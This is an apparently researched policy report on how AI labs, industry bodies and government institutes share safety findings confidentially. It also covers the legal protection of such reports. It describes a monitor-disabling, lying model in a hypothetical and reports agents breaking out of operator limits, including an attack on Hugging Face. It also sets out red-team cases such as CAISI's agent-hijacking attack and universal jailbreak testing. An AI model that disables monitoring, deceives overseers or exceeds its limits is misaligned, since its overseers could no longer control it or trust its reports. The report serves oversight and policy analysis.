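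The permitted uses allow engineers at the receiving lab to try the jailbreak on their own model, which counts as a vulnerability assessment, and add it to the tests that later models must pass. They can also train a filter to catch it and search their logs for users who have already tried it. The Forum has not said publicly whether the receiving lab must tell the finder what it learned or fix the flaw by a certain date, or what would happen to a company that used the prompt for something else.

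### What the Forum says the channel has achieved

In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had "successfully shared" information in the categories the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols. By May it had described the first year's results as promising and said they had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms. It did not identify any flaw that a shared warning had helped to fix, or any lab that had fixed one. The claims are plausible, since a company that receives a working jailbreak has good reason to test it, but they come from the organization that runs the exchange.

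The most specific result concerns dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a request to search a program for security holes could come from the program's owner or from a thief. The Forum used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to such prompts in cybersecurity and biology, along with datasets for evaluating them. This is a sensible problem for labs to work on together, because models need to avoid helping attackers without refusing honest specialists too often. In February the Forum said it aimed to share more about these resources later in the year, but as of September its list of publications had no entry devoted to them.

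Outside the Forum's own accounts, the main evidence that members use the channel concerns the copying of models through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The labs call distillation adversarial when someone does it at scale in breach of their terms. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, from unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts at adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The labs have a safety reason to cooperate, because a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, as Meserole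 told Congress. They also have a commercial reason, since US officials estimate that unauthorized distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to one of the unnamed sources. The sources also said that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what the companies shared.

In February the Forum announced that it would pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers, and would build further channels to governments and others where needed. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish, and to make its practices compatible with emerging incident-reporting systems. In May it still described the exchange as something it had piloted among its six members, and said it was "exploring" what it might share with governments.

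Meserole's testimony suggests some of the obstacles to sharing. He asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share with one another under antitrust law and export controls, the rules that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. He also wanted clarity on when information that a company volunteers to a government agency might become public. He advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels, including the voluntary arrangements between labs and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Building on trusted relationships, he argued, would be faster than starting new institutions. This advice favours his own organization, but the Forum's history gives it some support, since twenty months passed between its launch and the signing of the agreement. Even so, three Forum members hope to launch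 a separate standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### The limits of the agreement

As of December 2026, the companies known to share through the Forum are still Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole named these six in June, and the Forum's list of publications to September shows no seventh member or outside signatory. The November jailbreak framework came with endorsements from executives at every member except Meta, but this is weak evidence of anything because a company may have many reasons not to supply a quotation. Other developers, including xAI and the Chinese labs, are outside the channel, so they will hear of a flaw that also affects their models only if someone publishes it or tells them directly.

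For the purposes of membership, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The Forum chose this definition so that companies slightly behind the leaders could, in principle, join. The Forum's 2024 criteria, set out in *Membership*, also required a record of commitment to safety. That seems a reasonable condition for receiving a collection of working jailbreaks, although it excludes careless developers whose users might need the warnings most.

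The agreement is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the Forum's summary against it or see what happens when a member breaks the rules. The danger of helping attackers justifies keeping the findings secret, but it hardly justifies keeping the rules secret and does not explain why the Forum publishes no totals. NASA publishes how many reports it receives and how many alerts it sends without identifying any pilot. The Forum could publish one yearly figure for all six companies without revealing which had contributed.

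A count of exchanges would at least show whether members use the channel every week or twice a year, though the Forum would probably say that counts mislead. Meserole told Congress that channels should favour signal over volume, and a hundred trivial jailbreaks do matter less than one serious one. In May the Forum promised further updates and lessons "over the coming months". It lists no later update on information sharing among its publications up to September, so its public account of the agreement stops before the agent break-ins of July 2026.

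Sharing is voluntary, and a member that contributes nothing breaks no rule that the Forum has made public. The Forum also hasn't described any rule that only contributors receive findings, a condition that helped make sharing rational in the earlier payoff example. A company may therefore be able to collect the others' jailbreaks while keeping its own secret. In a group of six, though, specialists would probably notice a colleague who never contributed. The Forum says that a narrow and useful exchange sustains participation. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell without counts of what members share.

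**Funding and control.** Member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the operating board that oversees its director. The Forum has no equivalent of the separately paid director who gives NASA's reporting system some independence from its funder. In 2023 the founders promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's more recent account of its governance mentions only the director and the operating board. Members seem unlikely to hand jailbreaks to a body they do not control, so the channel may not be able to exist without industry control. But that control leaves the Forum poorly placed to reprimand a member that misuses a finding, or to tell the public that members have stopped sharing. The Forum stresses that it does not lobby, but that does not solve this problem.

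**Alignment training methods.** Alignment training aims to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, for instance by teaching it not to deceive the people who oversee it. The Forum's three categories cover what can go wrong, not methods that make models safer, so a lab that found a way to make its models more honest would have no obvious category to share it under. It is less clear whether a lab could share a finding that a common training technique makes models deceptive. The lab could argue that this is a flaw compromising the models' safety, but the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned data, all involve someone interfering with a model from outside.

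The Forum has not explained the omission, though its general argument for a narrow scope could explain it. Training methods are also among a lab's most valuable trade secrets, and some labs might not have signed an agreement that covered them. The Forum has published on parts of the subject, in a technical report on mitigations in June 2025 and a brief in January 2026 on monitoring models through their written reasoning. Such publications leave out anything a lab would share only with its rivals in confidence.

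## What can government AI institutes pass from one lab to another?

The Forum depends on what its members choose to share, but government testers can find flaws themselves. Because they test models from several competing labs, they are well placed to notice a flaw that recurs. The best-known testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI in the United States. Both reuse their tests on different labs' models, and UK AISI has published pooled results. There is no public case of either institute telling one lab about a flaw it found in another lab's model.

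### How the institutes get access

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and covered joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

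CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners in May 2026, and renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities. xAI is outside the Forum, so CAISI can reach a lab that the Forum's channel does not. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. CAISI can test in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part, so officials well outside CAISI may see what a lab shows it.

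UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. UK AISI has since signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government researchers material including models, training data and classifiers (filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that both institutes had access at various stages of a model's development. Anthropic seems unlikely to give OpenAI that much access.

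The institutes' announcements do not cover the terms that matter most for sharing between labs. NIST says that CAISI's agreements "support information-sharing", but the only purposes it mentions are product improvements and the government's own understanding of AI. Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that the labs' channels with the US government were "bilateral". The announcements also do not specify whether testers may use what they learn from one lab when they test another, or how long they may keep a lab's material.

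### One test, from access to public summary

In July 2025 CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account. CAISI's team had early access that helped it understand how the system worked, and it later tested the released version. The team found two previously unknown security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker.

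The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following the attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances it could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

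OpenAI wrote the public account, which came out on 12 September. UK AISI published a short note that referred readers to the companies' own posts, and NIST did the same on 25 September in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Other companies were also selling agents, some of which may have had similar weaknesses, but OpenAI, UK AISI and NIST mention no warning to them in the weeks between the fix and the announcement. From the announcement, any lab could learn that ordinary software bugs become more dangerous when combined with agent hijacking, but OpenAI left out the details an engineer would need to repeat the attack.

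UK AISI tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse from May to August 2025. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat safeguards across a range of harmful requests. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, a model with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI filed more than a dozen reports, OpenAI strengthened its defences, and the testers tried again.

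According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the project, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished developing the attack. Both sides had an interest in calling the project a success, but the detail about the warnings is more persuasive than the general verdict because it describes what an attacker would face.

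A developer chooses what to put in its blog posts and in its system card, the document it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The institutes can publish their own assessments, but they answer to governments. In June 2026 officials including the US national cyber director told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI went on testing internally. In November it had still not resumed publishing, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story. So for now, the public depends largely on developers to learn what CAISI has found in their models.

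### Running the same test on the next lab's model

An institute can build a test once and run it on every model it receives. UK AISI did this with its cybersecurity tasks, which range from novice to expert level. Giving different models the same kinds of task lets it compare systems whose developers would not exchange raw results. For example, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

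CAISI's work with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, produced a second shared test. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful work, and Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. The models often identified a question as risky but answered it anyway. That result gives any lab whose model was tested a reason to check that model.

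A Scale executive told FedScoop that governments need their own tests, because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. An institute can keep its questions secret from all the labs and still tell each one how its model did. The labs could not easily do this for one another, since the lab that wrote the test could train on the questions.

The testers' experience probably carries over as well. UK AISI worked on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards in the same period, and used manual and automated attacks on OpenAI's monitors. At least one technique that worked against one company has very likely turned up in tests of the other. Neither the institute nor the companies have documented a case, though, and they have some reason not to. If UK AISI's testers try an unusual attack on Anthropic's model, Anthropic's engineers may guess that the attack recently worked on another company's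 model.

### Publishing pooled results

In December 2025, after two years of testing, UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a public summary. It covers more than 30 systems and emphasizes models released up to October 2025, though UK AISI says it does not mean to compare particular models or developers. Before publishing the report, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

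Many of the graphs show only the best score any model had reached by each date, so a lab that knows its own score can see how far it is behind the leader but learns little about who the leader is. The graphs also show how fast the field is moving. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about 9 per cent of the time in late 2023 and half the time two years later. Success on UK AISI's tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The tests used simplified environments, and UK AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

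The findings on safeguards are more useful to a lab that wants to fix something. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so no developer can safely assume its own model is an exception. It also compared two leading systems, "Model A" and "Model B", released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in Model B as in Model A.

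Rivals would want to know what Model B's developer did, but a description could identify the company, and UK AISI does not give one. Even the six-month gap between releases narrows down which company it could be. Pooled results can show a lab that better protection is possible, but the lab still has to work out how to build it.

### Telling a second lab about a flaw

No published evidence shows that UK AISI or CAISI has reported a flaw found in one lab's model to another lab. UK AISI had an obvious opportunity to do so in the summer of 2026, when it knew about vulnerabilities in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI. It is not public whether any of these were the same, or whether either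 company heard about the other's.

An institute has good reason not to tell one lab about another's unfixed flaw, because it depends on voluntary access and a lab that learned of the disclosure might not send its next model. The institute could ask the first lab's permission, or wait until the lab had fixed the flaw. It could also run the same attack on the second lab's model. If the attack worked, the institute could report the flaw in that model without mentioning where the idea came from.

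I think this last method is the best use of an institute's position, and even weekly use would leave almost no public trace. But it protects only labs that have given the institute access, and the institute must have the second lab's model available when it finds the flaw. The method works well for jailbreaks, which testers can try on any model, but badly for training mistakes, because the institute would have to describe the mistake before another lab could look for it.

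One documented case comes close to a government agency passing safety information between labs. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, developed a classifier to detect misuse of AI for nuclear purposes, and Anthropic deployed it on conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic said in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the agency. The government supplied expertise, but Anthropic decided to share the method and chose to do so through an industry body. The method was also a defence that Anthropic was happy to advertise, which is easier to share than a weakness.

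In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The clearinghouse could carry warnings between rival labs, but its value to them will depend on whether it handles flaws in AI models or only the flaws that AI models find in other software.

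In October CAISI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break out of the limits their operators set. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices ask labs to report such incidents and near-misses to CAISI and a centre at the National Security Agency, and to give the public details as early as feasible, where appropriate. The reporting steps, as the outlet describes them, do not include warning other labs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that members of a NIST consortium gave feedback on the draft.

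### Sharing between countries

Institutes can also share findings with each other. In 2024 the American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety improvements. NIST later said that CAISI had completed its 2025 work with the two companies in partnership with UK AISI. The institutes also have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer. When two teams examine the same product, one may catch what the other misses, and the developer doesn't have to explain its system twice.

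It is less clear how much the institutes tell each other about a particular lab. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that UK AISI's findings feed into its work with companies, national security partners and "international counterparts", but not how much detail UK AISI shares with them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from several countries. In February 2026 UK AISI published the network's reflections on consensus and open questions in AI evaluation. Agreeing on how to test would help the institutes compare results, but it would not require any country to disclose a lab's flaws.

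National security rules can also keep a finding or a model from crossing borders. The June 2026 order suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, inside and outside the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. It would therefore have covered British testers unless the government exempted them. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

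### The EU AI Office can demand answers

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and can evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Office.

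These powers make it harder for a lab to hide a problem that the Office already suspects. They do less to encourage a lab to report a problem that nobody suspects, because doing so may give a regulator evidence against it. The Act also imposes confidentiality duties, so the Office could not simply forward one company's report to another. There is no public evidence that it acts as a go-between for labs. UK AISI and CAISI, by contrast, can offer labs fairly relaxed conversations but cannot require them to take part.

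### What weakens the channel

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected American organizations could use the model at that point. A year earlier Anthropic had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. UK AISI can still find flaws after release, but as eWeek points out, that is too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. Until UK AISI gets the model, it also can't test whether Mythos 5.1's weaknesses appear in other labs' models, or theirs in Mythos 5.1.

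**Money and staff.** CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The gap seems to affect results, since neither of the system cards that Transformer examined credited CAISI with finding a vulnerability. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) claims that UK AISI has the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body. CAISI still has respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But a small team has to choose between testing a new model thoroughly and checking whether a recently discovered attack works on other models.

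**Political direction.** In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. Officials also had CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. In the autumn the administration renamed the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the institute more money and attention. In either case, a lab might share less with CAISI if it believes the findings will become part of an argument in the White House.

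British ministers also changed their institute's direction when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to have stopped treating bias and discrimination as priorities. Bias also seems to fall outside the Forum's scope, so a lab that finds its model is biased may have no obvious way to share the finding confidentially. UK AISI still does some work beyond security, such as surveying people who use chatbots for emotional support.

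**Closeness to enforcement.** CAISI has no power to block a model, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which formally made the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that the tests appear to have had little influence on the decision. That may not reassure the labs much, because a company cannot tell in advance whether officials will ignore a frank report about its model or use it to justify restrictions.

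The executive order of June 2026 added to the uncertainty. It asked developers to submit advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, and it put security agencies and the Treasury in charge of a classified process for assessing them. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Labs are not avoiding government testers altogether. OpenAI, for example, lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's role. A company would understandably prefer a technical institute that wants to understand its model to a security agency that might stop its release. But even a lab that trusts CAISI's staff may worry that a freedom-of-information request could make its information public.

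## Is safety information given in confidence protected from disclosure?

Suppose an unreleased model switches off its monitoring software during testing, then tells the engineers that the software is still running. The lab reports this in confidence to CAISI and, separately, to the Frontier Model Forum. A journalist or competitor who filed a freedom-of-information request would probably not get the report. A court, a congressional committee or a state attorney general probably would, because American law has no general privilege for what an AI lab tells an intermediary. A confidentiality agreement wouldn't change that, because a contract cannot override a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over evidence.

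### Freedom-of-information requests

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The Forum is a private body, so nobody can use FOIA to get its copy of the report. CAISI's copy is an agency record, and CAISI would need an exemption to withhold it. The obvious one is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government.

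Courts often used to require proof that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, after a newspaper asked how much individual shops received through the food-stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

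The lab's report fits that description well, but the exemption has gaps. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in a case about suppliers of an execution drug, that the information itself must be commercial, and that it is not enough for its release to have commercial consequences. A flaw in a product the lab plans to sell should qualify, but a flaw in a research model it will never sell is a harder case. The exemption also may not cover CAISI's own test results, because CAISI produced them and did not have them "obtained from a person". If CAISI found the flaw itself, it might have to rely on exemptions for classified information or internal deliberations. Those exemptions protect the government's interests, and a later administration could choose not to use them.

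Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold a document but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act fills much of that gap by penalizing federal employees who disclose trade secrets or similar business information without legal authority. They can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue under this Act directly but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally have to warn the company before releasing it. The Act does not restrain the Forum's staff, because they are not federal employees.

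Recent practice suggests that officials lean towards secrecy. In August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models and the terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE, the new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. It then sued, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld every record it found, totalling 60 pages. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, said that even if material is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The case is only indirect evidence because the request concerned the government's own rules, not a lab's flaw, but it gives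 labs little reason to fear that officials will release their reports casually.

A lab could get stronger protection by sending its report to the Department of Homeland Security instead. Under a 2002 law, the department runs a programme for protected critical infrastructure information, meaning non-public information about the security of systems such as power grids, banks and communications networks. Information that a company volunteers to the programme is exempt from FOIA and from state disclosure laws. Unlike FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act, the 2002 law also bars anyone from using information submitted in good faith directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. But the programme was built for flaws in infrastructure, and it is doubtful whether a flaw in a model that no bank or power company uses yet would qualify.

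### Requests to state, British and EU authorities

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires labs to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The lab in the example might therefore have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law, along with the regular summaries that large developers send of the risks from using their models internally. It also lets developers black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details in documents they publish.

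These clauses keep a report from the public, but officials can still act on it. SB 53 does not stop California's attorney general, who enforces it, from using a report against the lab that filed it. Officials may also pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) recommends private reports for details too sensitive to publish, but concedes that regulators may still find a lab's practices concerning even if the lab publishes only summaries.

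New York's RAISE Act also combines private reports to the state with public documents that developers may redact, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to protect the lab in December 2026. Until then, protection for a report sent to New York officials would depend on the state's general freedom-of-information law. Apart from trade secrets, that law exempts a company's submissions only if release would cause substantial injury to its competitive position, which is close to the test the Supreme Court abandoned for federal records.

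UK AISI is part of a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Officials could refuse a request for the lab's report under section 41, which covers information that an outsider supplied in confidence, or section 43, which covers trade secrets and commercial interests. Under section 43 they must weigh the public interest in release. Section 41 has no separate balancing test, but the public interest can still defeat a claim for breach of confidence. UK AISI's own test results fit section 41 badly because the institute produces them itself, as with CAISI's results under Exemption 4. Sections 23 and 24 also protect material from the security services and information withheld for national security.

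Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. It also protects the effective conduct of investigations and lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore still rely on a lab's report when deciding whether to fine that lab.

### Court discovery

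A lawsuit can force disclosure of much more than a public-records request can. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side obtains evidence, a plaintiff can demand relevant documents that are not privileged, within limits of cost and proportion. Secrecy alone is not a ground for refusing. Federal judges usually issue a protective order for trade secrets, which restricts who may read the documents. California's courts recognise a qualified privilege for trade secrets, but a plaintiff can overcome it by showing that the information is necessary to the case.

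The plaintiff would first seek evidence from the lab, which still has its test logs, its internal messages and copies of both reports. Telling CAISI protects none of these from disclosure, and reporting the flaw may weaken the lab's defense, because a dated report proves what the lab knew and when. If the lab released the model anyway and someone was harmed, the report would be strong evidence of recklessness. If the lab's lawyers wrote a confidential analysis of the flaw, sending it to the Forum could waive the attorney–client privilege that would otherwise keep it out of court.

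The parties to a lawsuit can also subpoena outsiders. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small AI policy non-profit, in its litigation with co-founder Elon Musk. Encode was not a party to the case but had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, according to The San Francisco Standard's *OpenAI thinks its critics are funded by billionaires* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes a similar demand to another group, the Midas Project, for all its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it wanted to uncover conflicts of interest and ties to competitors.

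The Forum would be a more natural target in a lawsuit about an unsafe model. If its staff didn't store members' findings, it would have none to hand over under a subpoena, but each company that received the warning would still have a copy.

Getting the report from CAISI would be harder. Federal agencies have their own rules about when employees may testify or produce documents in other people's lawsuits, and state courts generally cannot enforce a subpoena against them. A plaintiff would seldom need to get it from the agency, given what the lab holds.

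### Legislators, investigators and regulators

FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress. A committee could ask CAISI for the report or subpoena the lab and the Forum. The Constitution bars lawsuits against members who read a confidential document aloud at a hearing. The 2002 infrastructure programme also allows disclosure to congressional committees.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all material on the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. An unnamed source in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic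 and OpenAI over safety incidents* said the FTC also planned to subpoena third-party organizations. The source did not name them, but they could plausibly include bodies that hold labs' safety reports. Material that the FTC collects this way is exempt from FOIA, but the exemption would not help a lab that is worried about the FTC itself.

A regulator might also receive the lab's report without asking for it. CAISI cannot fine anyone, but FOIA would not stop it from passing the report to an agency that can, and the Trade Secrets Act probably would not either. CAISI's unpublished agreements with the labs may restrict such transfers. CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so Congress has never written confidentiality rules specifically for its work.

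### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

This Act comes closest to full protection. Congress passed it to encourage companies to share warnings about cyberattacks with the government and with one another. It covers "cyber threat indicators" (descriptions of attacks and security weaknesses) and "defensive measures" against them. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information not directly related to the threat. If the lab's report qualifies, the Act protects it in several ways.

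- **Disclosure:** the government's copy is exempt from FOIA and from state public-records laws, and sharing the report with the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection.
- **Liability:** nobody can sue the lab for sharing the information. When a company reports to the federal government, this protection generally applies only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's system, so an email to CAISI would not normally qualify. Sharing between companies does qualify.
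- **Antitrust:** companies that exchange indicators, or help each other against a cyber threat, do not thereby break antitrust law.
- **Regulation:** federal and state authorities cannot use the information to regulate or punish the lab's lawful activities, though they may use it to develop cybersecurity rules and to prosecute certain crimes.

The Act lets companies share information for cybersecurity purposes "notwithstanding any other provision of law", a phrase that Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes as critical to companies' confidence. Its liability shield covers sharing a warning, but not the failure behind it. If a lab's agent broke into a hospital's network, nobody could sue the lab for telling other labs how it happened. The hospital could still sue over the break-in and demand the lab's internal records. The Act preserves any existing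 privilege, but it does not make shared information privileged in court.

**Does a model's misbehaviour count as a cyber threat?** The Act defines a threat by its possible effect on the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information in it, and does not expressly require a human attacker. It also counts a method of defeating a security control as a threat indicator, so the way the model switched off its monitoring software very likely qualifies. A lawyer could argue that the model's lie to the engineers also qualifies because it helped to conceal an attack, but the Act covers only what is necessary to describe the threat or weakness. A study of how often the model lies on unrelated tasks would go well beyond that. The Act might therefore protect the lab's account of the disabled monitoring but not its findings about the model's lying, which matter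 more to alignment researchers.

The same distinction applies to other findings. Data poisoning fits the Act fairly well. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat it as an attack on integrity, one of the properties the Act protects, and recommend that the Department of Homeland Security establish a centre for sharing such threats. A model's ability to help design a pathogen almost certainly falls outside the Act because it does not threaten a computer system. Jailbreaks fall in between. A prompt that makes a model write malware is more likely to be covered than one that makes it describe a nerve agent, even if the technique is identical. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer product's terms of service.

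The Act is in force as of the start of December 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. The table shows its status since its original ten-year term ended.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired as a government shutdown began |
| November 2025 | The deal to reopen the government revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It lapsed again for a few days |
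| 3 February 2026 | The president signed an extension to 30 September, retroactive to the original expiry |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding law extended it to 11 December |

Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that the February extension changed only the expiry date. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act until 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The definition accompanies provisions on AI used for cybersecurity, so it would not obviously settle whether the Act covers a model's own misbehaviour. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on free speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)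 reports. Another short extension is more likely than a long renewal. By 30 November a further stopgap funding measure looked inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, and such measures have extended the Act before.

The lapses may have mattered less than industry groups claim. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the first lapse seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing. In July, however, industry groups told House leaders that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Under the Act, information shared while it is in force stays protected after it expires. But a lawyer deciding during a lapse whether to send a new warning cannot be sure it will be protected,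 because Congress may not make the next renewal retroactive.

### California's suit against OpenAI

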